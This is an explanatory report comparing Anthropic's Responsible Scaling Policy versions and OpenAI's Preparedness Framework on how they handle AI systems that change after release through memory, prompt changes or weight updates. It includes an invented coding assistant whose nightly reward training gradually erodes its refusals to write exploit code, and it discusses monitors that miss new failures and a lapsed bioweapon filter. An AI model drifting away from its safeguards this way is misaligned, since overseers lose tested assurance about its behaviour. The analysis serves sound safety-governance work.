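# AI developers' safety frameworks and the assumption of a fixed model version

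## What is a fixed model version, and how can a model change in service?

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies publish their own. Most of the requirements in these policies apply to a particular model when it is released, which works well if the product doesn't change afterward. But many AI products now change while people use them, and the frameworks handle some of those changes much better than others.

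Safety frameworks are based on capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, at which the framework calls for stronger protections. Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold requires testing. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University, sketches such a test in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026): experts give the model increasingly sophisticated requests, measure how much dangerous information it returns, and write a report.

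The stronger protections, known as safeguards, are filters on requests and answers, limits on who gets access, monitoring of use, and security against theft of the model. Safeguards also depend on test results. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 preprint, that developers calibrate their monitors on what they saw before release. If the system then changes, a monitor may raise false alarms over inputs the system has learned to handle, or miss a kind of failure that did not exist at release.

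A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a release to report its tests, safeguards and remaining risks. Barez discusses the closely related model card, which records capabilities and limits at one point in time. He argues that if a system keeps learning, its model card soon describes something that no longer exists.

### Weights, checkpoints, models and systems

A large language model is a neural network, a vast number of simple units joined by connections. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, gives the standard account of how such a model works and is trained. Each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until inputs lead to useful outputs. Later training adjusts them again so that the model behaves appropriately, for instance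 by declining harmful requests.

People cannot tell what a model can do by reading its weights. Even a specialist who knew that −0.180 and 0.191 were weights would struggle to work out what the model was for, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. So developers mostly find out what a model can do by running it and looking at its answers.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a model's weights at one moment. One more training step produces a different checkpoint, usually a very similar one. A model version is a checkpoint that a developer can test, name and serve to users. Barez gives "GPT-4-0613" as a label precise enough that everyone in the field knows what it refers to. Product names are less precise, because a company can change the weights without changing the name or the user noticing.

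Users interact with an AI system. Pacchiardi and colleagues define an AI model as "a computational construct that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs", and an AI system as one or more models together with an interface and the configuration that connects them. In a commercial chatbot, the system includes the model's weights, written instructions from the developer, tools such as web search, any stored memory, and filters.

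### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

Barez describes the usual order of work as Train → Freeze → Evaluate → Deploy. The developer trains the model, fixes its weights, tests the fixed copy and releases it. Feedback from users may go into a later version, but that version goes through the same steps before it replaces the old one, so no version is trained while it is in use.

Freezing a model allows test results to apply to the version users receive. In Barez's outline, a developer gives model M to a government testing institute, which evaluates it and reports its findings. The developer then deploys the same model, so the report still applies.

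In their preprint, Pacchiardi and colleagues use z for everything inside a system that can affect its answer, including its weights, stored notes and the conversation so far. The answer to an input x is then a random draw from a probability distribution, p(· | z, x). If the system is in state z₀ on release day, a tester that day draws answers from p(· | z₀, x). If every user also gets z₀, their answers come from the same distribution, and the test is a sample of the answers users will get. The preprint's term for this property is "temporal and user invariance", meaning that the same input gives the same distribution of answers regardless of who asks or when.

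Once z has changed, the old test is still evidence, but about a system related to the one now being served, so somebody has to show that the two behave alike on the point in question. If the two are the same, nobody has to show this, but the test may still be inadequate. Testers try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and a test of bare weights leaves out whatever the tools and instructions add. Barez points out that current safety methods and governance frameworks assume the tested and served systems are the same.

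Barez contrasts the frozen lifecycle with a learning one, Train → Evaluate → Deploy ↔ Update ↔ Drift, in which the model keeps training on its users' behaviour after release. The institute tested M, but users get M′, then M″, and so on. He also notes that outsiders have little insight into how often companies update even their frozen models, so testers partly take the frozen lifecycle on trust.

### Forms of in-service change

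In-service change means any change to a deployed system after its release assessment, whoever or whatever makes it. The table sorts the five main forms by what changes. Its levels come from Pacchiardi and colleagues, who classify systems by which part of the system changes when it learns from experience.

| Form | What changes | Level | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint under the same product name | The weights, by the developer's decision | None: a version release | Wide |
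| Changed prompt, tool or filter | The parts around the weights, by the developer's decision | None | Wide |
| Learning within a conversation | The text the model has in view | In-context | Wide |
| Stored memory | An external store that the system reads and writes | Storage-based | Wide |
| Weights updated from use | The weights, automatically | Parameter-based | Mainly research, with some specialised products |

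The top two rows fall outside the levels because Pacchiardi and colleagues reserve "continual learning" for systems that adapt continuously and on their own. They expressly exclude new version releases and one-off fine-tuning (extra training on a chosen set of examples) by a user. The same reasoning excludes a developer's edit to a prompt. This definition is sensible for a theory of learning systems, but a safety framework has to cover other changes too. A developer can connect a model to a new tool or loosen a filter without changing the weights, and the product may become much more useful to someone with bad intentions.

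A model learns within a conversation through its context window, the text it can take into account at once. This text includes earlier messages, uploaded files and tool results, all of which shape the next answer. OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated this kind of learning in 2020, and by early 2026 several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens (word fragments), according to Transformer. The model loses what it learned when the session ends, but a long conversation can still make it less likely to refuse requests during that session.

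Stored memory survives the session. Transformer explains that when Claude appears to remember a user, the system is looking up notes in a separate database, without using the weights to remember. Document retrieval and the written "skills" that some agents load when needed work the same way. Companies are promoting stored memory heavily. The Indian Express' *What is the 'Muse Wonder' model* reported that Meta unveiled Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026 with an "Active Memory" feature, which Meta claims keeps a user's context for weeks or months.

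Changes to a model's weights are harder to undo than changes to its stored notes. If a system retrieves a harmful document, its operator can delete the document. But if training on live use has put something harmful into the weights, Barez writes, no reliable method exists for removing it. New learning can also overwrite the weights that encode refusals, because they are not separate from the rest. Researchers have long known the general problem as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new tends to lose what it learned before.

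Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system frozen if it treats every query independently, with nothing carried over from one turn to the next. Hardly any chatbot is frozen by that standard, although nearly all of them run on frozen weights. In January 2026, Barez used the term "continual learning" only for changes to the weights, excluding memory and retrieval. The later preprint, which he co-authored, includes both.

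A product can combine these levels, and stored memory and weight updates can each be specific to one user or shared by all users. This matters to a tester because two people using a product with personal memory on the same afternoon are using different systems, while central weight updates give them the same system, but one that differs from last month's.

### Do frontier models learn from use yet?

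Barez judged in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was "pretty far by AI timelines". Lawfare, the legal and security publication, also wrote in February that frontier models were not yet capable of it. Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. But Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on the subject, thought the latest methods probably just made models forget a little less.

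As of late November 2026, Barez's view still held for the leading laboratories' flagship models, as far as outsiders can tell. None of these laboratories appears to have announced a flagship model whose weights change as it learns from live use, but this is weak evidence because a company could deploy such a model without saying so.

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, a paper from Google Research and Cornell University, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) still describe language models as "largely static after their initial deployment". They propose a model that alternates between two phases. While awake, it takes in new information and holds it in parts of the network that update quickly. While asleep, it activates unused weights in slower parts, transfers the recent knowledge into them, and then trains on practice data it has generated. They argue that there is no clear line between training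 and use for such a model.

Google Research (2026) presented the method on its blog on 27 October. It remains a laboratory result. The experiments used small open models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights, and the models were given new facts in documents rather than in conversations with users, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. Google gave no plan for adding the method to Gemini.

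A preprint of 16 November reports that an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them and raised its score on held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8% in the best session. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication. Each session started from the original weights, so the changes did not accumulate.

Practice differs outside the leading laboratories, which is the main qualification to Barez's view. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, already retrains deployed models on what its users do, according to its own accounts. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain and two colleagues, 2025) describes how the company does this with Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor has extended the approach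 to Composer, its coding agent, with a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

Each new Composer checkpoint still goes through automatic tests before users get it, but the whole process takes only hours. Updating the model this way is much closer to parameter-based learning than to an ordinary release, though it could also be called a very fast series of version releases. The changes come from live use and follow a standing routine.

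It is debatable whether Composer is a frontier model. Cursor built Composer 2.5, the May 2026 version, on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. But *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reported in June that Composer 2.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower reasoning settings in coding comparisons.

The practice is also becoming available as a commercial service. Trajectory, an 18-person start-up, sells a platform that collects feedback on a customer's open model and uses it to retrain the model. Its customers include Nvidia and the legal AI company Harvey, and its founders stress that people stay in control of the training. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that Trajectory had raised $45 million.

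### An invented coding assistant

To compare frameworks, suppose a company sells a coding assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Every night, the company updates the assistant's weights based on which suggestions users accepted or rejected that day. Barez uses a similar hypothetical assistant, and Cursor's Tab is a close real example.

The update could work as Jain explains for Tab, in simplified form. The company wants the assistant to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. So an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

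0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when *p* is above 0.25. Training then shifts the weights so that suggestions which earned a reward become more likely and those which incurred a cost become less likely. The method has a built-in pull towards frequent release. Its estimates hold only for suggestions that came from the current weights, so after each update the company has to serve the new model to collect fresh data.

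The rest of the set-up is as follows:

- On day 0 the company tests the assistant fully and publishes a system card. The assistant refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default.
- All users share one set of weights. The assistant keeps no memory between sessions, and its instructions, tools and filters stay the same, so only the weights change.
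- Each night an automatic test checks that the assistant still codes well. Nobody repeats the safety tests.
- The product keeps its name throughout.

After six months the assistant has gone through about 180 updates. Each may be tiny, and the company may not have intended any of their side effects. Suppose a user asks for code that exploits a vulnerability. A refusal gets a reward of 0 if the company counts it as showing nothing, and −0.25 if the company counts it as a rejected suggestion. Working exploit code that the user accepts gets 0.75. The reward does not distinguish a justified refusal from a useless suggestion, and many of the users who push back against refusals will be security professionals with a good reason to ask. Barez describes how this could lead a model to refuse less and less without anyone attacking it. How far real systems move has to be measured, but on day 180 the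 company only has results from the safety tests it ran on day 0.

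## Which parts of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy depend on a fixed model?

If the company behind the coding assistant had adopted Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whether it had to repeat the safety tests by day 180 would depend on which version it chose. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, in two generations. Up to version 2.2, a model had to pass an assessment, and failing it had set consequences. Since version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic has reported on its models every few months and explained why it thinks the remaining risk is justified. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest.

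Neither version 2.2 nor version 3.4 has a capability threshold for cyberattacks, the most likely danger from the assistant. For the comparison, we assume that the company has written such a threshold and applies Anthropic's procedures to it.

### Versions 1.0 to 2.2: a model has to pass

The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy used "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, to pair levels of ability with the protections needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before its models reached the next level. In version 1.0, "ASL" could refer to a model as well as to a set of protections. Version 2.0, from October 2024, used the term only for protections, so that Anthropic could match them to particular abilities instead of to broad classes of model.

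The last version of this generation, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, starts with a quick preliminary assessment. Its purpose is to find out whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through comprehensive testing. Either of two conditions is enough:

- The model's results on automated tests in risky fields have improved by as much as a fourfold rise in effective compute would produce.
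- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of getting more out of a model have accumulated.

If neither condition holds, no further testing is necessary, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can order it anyway.

Effective compute expresses an improvement in performance as the extra training computation that would have produced it. If a developer doubles the computation and also makes its algorithms twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so the measure leaves out most later changes to a model. The six-month condition covers those later changes, and it uses calendar time because Anthropic had no way to measure how much fine-tuning, better prompts and better tools add to a model's abilities.

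This clause covers changes to a model already in use better than one might expect from a policy built around releases. Anthropic applied the preliminary assessment to "both new and existing models, as needed". The comparison is with the reference version, meaning the last fully assessed one, so a long series of small updates counts as one large change. On a natural reading, the coding assistant would be due for comprehensive testing at about day 180. Anthropic aimed to finish such testing within about a month, or by about day 210.

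Under version 1.0, the interval between evaluations was three months. In an October 2024 review that remains on its policy page, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It said that the delay had let its teams draw out the model's abilities more fully, and that it was extending the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The delay was minor, but the extension doubled the time for which a model could change without a full test. Anthropic's reason is fair, since a rushed test can miss an ability that the model has. A separate problem is how well any calendar or compute trigger suits a model that learns every night.

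Version 1.0 called for a sixfold buffer between the models Anthropic tested and the level of danger, so that a model that passed would stay safe while development continued. The same review disclosed that Anthropic had not designed its tests in one field to establish that buffer, and Anthropic said its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence. Version 2.0 replaced the number with informal forecasts. A footnote in version 2.2 still allows some headroom in case someone else modifies a tested model, either a customer using Anthropic's fine-tuning service or a thief who has stolen it. Anthropic added that the effect of such changes was very difficult to estimate.

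Comprehensive testing measures what a model can do, including things it would normally refuse to do. Anthropic required testers to assume that attackers could get around refusals, and so to test versions without the usual safety training. Testers using this method on day 180 would learn whether the assistant had become better at writing exploits, but they might not learn that it had stopped refusing to write them, because the policy assesses safeguards, including refusals, separately.

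The safeguards assessment depends much less on a fixed model. Once a model needs the stronger ASL-3 protections against misuse, Anthropic must state in advance what evidence would show that the deployed system is still within the accepted range of risk, and review the system "on a reasonable cadence". It must also re-approve the protections at least once a year. But these requirements apply only when a model reaches a threshold, or when Anthropic cannot rule out that it has, as with the precautionary switch to ASL-3 in May 2025.

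If Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold, it has to treat the model as having crossed it. If it then cannot provide the required protections immediately, it can use interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model in one field. If those are also inadequate, it has to withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. If the failure is in security, it has to delete the weights and pause the training of any model that is at least as capable until security is good enough.

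By early 2026, it was becoming difficult to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. One threshold in version 2.2 of the policy was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling this out now required more subjective judgement than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's abilities. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision.

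### Versions 3.0 to 3.4: reports on a schedule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, keeps capability thresholds but changes what follows from them. A table lists what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. Its main new duty is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the dangers of its models, its protections and whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The policy states that these reports, unlike system cards, will not accompany each new release.

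The relevant clauses now stand as follows in version 3.4, which is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as revised in July.

| Clause | What Anthropic assesses | When | What follows | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Report (3.1, 3.3) | All publicly deployed models, and internal models with significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier reports covered | Every 3–6 months, as of a stated coverage date | Risk ratings, and a reasoned view on whether benefits justify the risks | The next scheduled report |
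| Off-cycle update, public model (3.1) | One model | On public deployment, if it is significantly more capable than all models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | A published analysis of that model | Deployment of another such model |
| Off-cycle update, internal model (3.1) | One model | Within 30 days of determining that its misalignment or automated-research risks significantly exceed those of all models analysed | A published analysis of that model | Another such determination |
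| Changes to safeguards (3.2, 3.3) | The protections described in a Risk Report | Throughout the period between reports | Anthropic keeps to the description, or tracks and reports the deviation | Any noteworthy change |
| Automated research threshold (1) | Anthropic's models together, and the pace of AI progress | No set moment | Outside review, if the Risk Report has significant redactions | Open to continuing observation |

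The off-cycle clauses cover models that appear between Risk Reports. Anthropic revised them in version 3.3, from May 2026, according to its changelog. The February text required a separate discussion of a newly deployed model if it was significantly more capable than any model in the most recent Risk Report. The July text widens the comparison to every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, including in a system card.

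Suppose a Risk Report covers model A. Anthropic then releases and analyses a much stronger model B, and a month later releases model C, which is slightly better than B. Under the February wording, C needs its own discussion because it is far ahead of A. Under the July wording it doesn't, because C is compared with B. This avoids repetition, and small changes still count. If Anthropic made a dozen small improvements to B and analysed none of them, the comparison would still be with B as analysed, so the improvements would add up. But this only helps if an improved B counts as a newly deployed model, and the policy has no rule on when an update makes a new model.

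The internal clause also became narrower. In February it covered significant additional risks under any of the policy's thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons. By July it covered only misalignment and automated research, presumably because outsiders cannot easily misuse a model used only inside the company.

Claude Mythos Preview became a test case for the original wording within weeks. Anthropic began using the model internally on 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect. On 7 April it announced the model and published an update on the model's alignment risk, rating the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In the 2026 forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a critic asked whether the update came too late.

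The critic's argument about the public release is stronger. Anthropic had given the model to launch partners, including Amazon, Apple and Google, some weeks before the announcement. It treated the April release as a public deployment even though that release reached only selected organisations, so it is hard to see why the earlier one didn't count. The critic found the case on the internal clause unclear. Publication came 42 days after internal deployment, but the 30-day limit runs from when Anthropic determines that a model poses significantly greater risks, and the policy sets no deadline for deciding this. Anthropic could therefore have met the limit by reaching its conclusion on or after 8 March.

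The critic thought the lapse mattered little for catastrophic risk, and more as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist. The gap is more serious for a model that changes while deployed, because both off-cycle clauses depend on Anthropic first recognising that it has a significantly more capable or more dangerous model, and when change is gradual there is no obvious day to check. Version 3.4 still doesn't define "publicly deploy", and the 30 days still start when Anthropic makes its own determination.

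Two of the July changes affect what the policy assesses. One lets a Risk Report describe the situation as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Previously, a report had to cover all models that were public when it was published. Anthropic said the change would make it easier to be thorough without adding very recent developments at short notice. Since reports can be six months apart, the information in the latest one may be about seven months old when the next one appears.

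The other change further revised the threshold for automated research. In February, Anthropic asked whether "a model" could compress two years of AI progress into one. Under the July text, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress runs at double its normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research, in a way that seems likely to speed up progress further.

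Progress multiplies from year to year, so doubling its rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a threefold increase in computation and a threefold increase in efficiency, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year brings two years' progress, or 9 × 9 = 81. The test compares progress with both the expected rate and the fastest rate over at least three model generations without much help from AI. This is the only threshold in the policy that doesn't need a fixed model, since someone could apply it without knowing which checkpoint was in use on which day. Anthropic admits, though, that it has proved hard to put into practice.

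Anthropic's policy also allows for assessing models in groups. In a footnote in versions 3.0 and 3.4, Anthropic notes that a developer might cover a broad category of models with a single analysis, so that a new release would not always need a new one. The footnote is part of the recommendations for the industry and makes no commitment about Anthropic's own models. A more cautious clause in section 3.3 covers Anthropic's own Risk Reports, in which it will probably analyse similar models together and justify each grouping. A developer could use a clause like that for the nightly versions of a coding assistant, but it would have to argue that the versions were similar, and the policy doesn't specify how similar they must be or how to measure similarity.

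### What the August 2026 Risk Report covered

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, with an appendix listing all Claude models by release date. The second came out on 14 August, 30 days after its coverage date of 15 July, which is the maximum the new rule allows.

Claude Opus 5 came out between the coverage date of Anthropic's risk report and its publication, so the report did not have to cover it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarked that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now felt like quite a while.

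The August report is most informative about models that the public cannot use. Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, and judged it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, its strongest released model at the coverage date. Mowshowitz noted that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview but scored lower, so a later version is not always more capable on a given measure.

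Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so a policy tied strictly to public release would not have covered it. Mowshowitz thought there could be several good reasons to hold the model back, such as that it might be specialised for internal tasks, or too capable or dangerous to release. Section 3.1 requires a report to include an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report, so outsiders depend on Anthropic's judgement of which internal models meet that threshold. Anthropic's August estimate of the harm that misaligned models might cause covered Mythos 5 and Model 2.

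In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. Three weeks later, Anthropic included the new rating in the system card for a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, and referred to the August report and the uncertainty the incidents had caused.

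The report also described a safeguard failure. Anthropic had used filters against help with biological weapons since May 2025, but they did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious matter in the report. Even thorough release tests of the model and its filters would probably have missed the failure, because the fault lay in where the filters were running.

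### Have the reports loosened the tie to a release?

Anthropic's policy now arguably depends less on a fixed model. Anthropic must review every public model at least twice a year, even if it has released nothing new, whereas version 2.2 required full testing again only if a model met the conditions for being notably more capable. Incidents can change a rating, as they did in August, and that rating can then carry over to the next model. The policy can also cover unreleased models.

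The clause on safeguards goes furthest in covering changes made after a Risk Report. Under section 3.2, when a Risk Report describes a protection, Anthropic must either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes. It must also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. The clause would apply if a developer loosened a filter between releases, even if the model's weights stayed the same. In the contractor episode, the reporting process worked, but slowly. The gap closed in April, and the public learned of it in August.

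No clause does the same for changes to the model itself. For each model in scope, Anthropic has to report capability and alignment evaluations and their results, but it doesn't have to rerun them on the weights in use at the coverage date. If a company updated a model's weights under the same name, it could publish a new Risk Report that relied on tests of the old weights, and readers couldn't tell from the date on the cover. Anthropic may well retest in practice, especially after a large update, but the policy leaves that to its judgement.

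Under version 3.4, the coding assistant's maker would have to include it in a Risk Report by about day 180, or sooner if the maker chose the shorter interval. That is earlier than the day-210 target under version 2.2, but the report could repeat the results from day 0. The off-cycle clause for public models would probably not apply before then, because it depends on a model becoming significantly more *capable*, and an assistant that has gradually stopped refusing to write exploits may be no better at writing them than it was at the start.

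The safeguards clause might cover the change instead, if the first report had described refusals as a protection. But the clause binds the company's "practices", and the company could say that its practice of training the assistant to refuse on day 0 had not changed, only the result. Anthropic would probably reject such a narrow reading, since under its policy risk should not rise, but the wording is ambiguous.

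The reports have made the timing of reviews, the safeguards and the overall risk rating less dependent on a particular release. Evidence about what a model can do still comes from tests of particular checkpoints, and between reports Anthropic must publish a new analysis only when it recognises a new model as a significant advance.

### The objection that the newer text binds less

The objection concerns what Anthropic must do when an assessment goes badly. In version 3.0, Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and that it no longer makes that commitment alone. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to restrict or withdraw a model if it couldn't provide the protections the model needed. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk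 assessment is adequate and what to do next. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must also approve the report.

Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the automated research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

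Anthropic replies that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do together. It argues that if one developer paused while the others went on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It therefore separates what it expects to achieve by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

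That is a serious argument about pausing alone, and its strength depends on how far behind the competitors are and how they would respond. It has little to do with re-evaluation, because a company that won't stop unless its rivals do can still test its deployed models on a fixed schedule, which is a far smaller burden than a pause. Anthropic gave a different reason in 2024 for dropping specific numbers, which was that particular testing methods may become outdated as research moves on. This is convincing for the sixfold buffer, which nobody knew how to measure, but less so for a rule requiring new tests after six months of changes to a model, since that takes only a calendar and a record of what was last tested.

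## Which parts of the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other frameworks depend on a fixed model?

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic treated six months of accumulated changes as a reason to test a model again. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, sets no interval, in months or in computation, after which the company must retest a model already in use. OpenAI assesses deployments, so whether it retests a changed model largely depends on whether the change counts as a deployment.

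### Which deployments OpenAI assesses

OpenAI's framework covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

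Under OpenAI's framework, a model has High cybersecurity capability if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It has Critical capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. The maker of the coding assistant could therefore adopt the framework unchanged, without setting its own cyber threshold.

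OpenAI applies the framework to "any new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks its existing safeguards don't address. It gives four examples:

- Every frontier model that it plans to release externally.
- Any agentic system (one that carries out long tasks by itself) that substantially advances the state of the art, including significant systems used only inside the company.
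- A significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune it or adding major features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.
- An incremental update, or a smaller model distilled from a larger one, with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability.

Under the third example, OpenAI has to ask whether its earlier assessment still holds when it connects an old model to a powerful new tool, a case that Anthropic's rules on new models miss. The same applies when OpenAI first turns on stored memory. It's less clear whether it applies to the notes that accumulate over the following months, because OpenAI doesn't launch them as a new feature.

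The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. It also reviews test results and recommends what to do, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group.

### Small updates and the tests meant for them

OpenAI's rule on incremental updates is somewhat circular. OpenAI must assess an update that has become unexpectedly more capable, but it usually has to assess the update to find that out. According to a footnote, a model fine-tuned, distilled or compressed from one below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly.

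This is a sensible default for a single update. Most fine-tuning doesn't make a harmless model dangerous, and staff who ran full tests on every variant would have less time for the models that matter. Other evidence, such as a sudden jump in ordinary coding scores, could also prompt developers to look more closely.

OpenAI also has automated tests for frequent releases, called Scalable Evaluations. It introduced them because advances in reasoning let it produce better models more often, with less training than before. The tests measure proxies for a dangerous ability, and OpenAI decides beforehand what score on each test would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" with human experts or outside evaluators.

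A company could remove the circularity by running tests like these on every nightly version of a coding assistant. But OpenAI promises them only for covered models, and whether a small update is covered depends on how much the model has changed.

It also matters which version the company compares an update with. Suppose it measures the assistant on 100 problems that ask for working exploit code. In this invented case, the assistant solves 10% on day 0 and gains 0.2 percentage points a night, so it solves 46% by day 180. A success rate *p* measured on *n* problems has a standard error of

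√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

or 3 points on day 0. Comparing each version with the previous night's would therefore reveal nothing, because a gain of 0.2 points is far smaller than the noise. If the company compares each version with day 0 instead, the gain on night 50 is 10 points, from 10% to 20%. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.1 × 0.9/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.05,

or 5 points. The gain is twice that, which is roughly where statisticians start to take a difference seriously.

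OpenAI's footnote refers to models derived from one that OpenAI "previously determined" not to be High, but it doesn't specify which earlier model an update should be compared with. If the phrase means a model that someone assessed, every nightly version is compared with day 0. If an update inherits its parent's status, the baseline moves every night, and no single update is ever significant. A fixed danger score avoids this problem once someone runs the test, but the choice of baseline affects whether anyone thinks the test is necessary.

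### Would OpenAI's tests notice the loss of refusals?

OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, as Anthropic did under version 2.2. These tests would also fail to detect that an assistant had become more willing to write exploits but no better at writing them.

That gap is smaller than it may seem. By OpenAI's reasoning, an assistant below High couldn't contribute much to severe harm even if it answered every request, so the framework doesn't depend on its refusals. Refusals matter once a model is High, because OpenAI may then count them among the safeguards that justify deployment.

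One of OpenAI's clauses works well even if a model's weights keep changing. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The review doesn't depend on a new release, and OpenAI lists ways to gather the evidence from live use, such as counting successful attempts to get around refusals. But the clause only applies once somebody finds a problem, and a monitor calibrated on the day-0 model might not detect it.

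### Safeguards before deployment or during development

OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High threshold. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In the framework's table of thresholds, OpenAI also commits to halting development at Critical until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

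The distinction between development and deployment is clear enough if development ends when deployment starts, though it was never perfectly sharp. For example, OpenAI requires security against theft while it is still developing a High model, and safeguards against misalignment before it uses a High cyber model widely inside the company.

Development of the coding assistant doesn't end. Suppose the assistant is below the High threshold on day 0 and crosses it on night 120. If every nightly version counts as an updated deployment, the company can keep serving the version from night 119 until the safeguards are ready. This works only if the company tests each version before users get it. If the updates don't count, the deadline was day 0, four months before the company had any reason to think it needed the safeguards.

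Version 2 of OpenAI's framework doesn't specify what should happen next. OpenAI can ask for an urgent review if a risk develops quickly, and its leaders can respond as they see fit. Anthropic's version 2.2 was more specific. The company had to use interim protections that gave the same assurance or withdraw the model.

The Critical rule fits continuing development better because it applies throughout. But halting development would only stop the nightly updates, and users would still have the version that had just become Critical. To address that, the company would have to treat continued service as a deployment decision, and OpenAI mostly describes deployment as something it approves beforehand.

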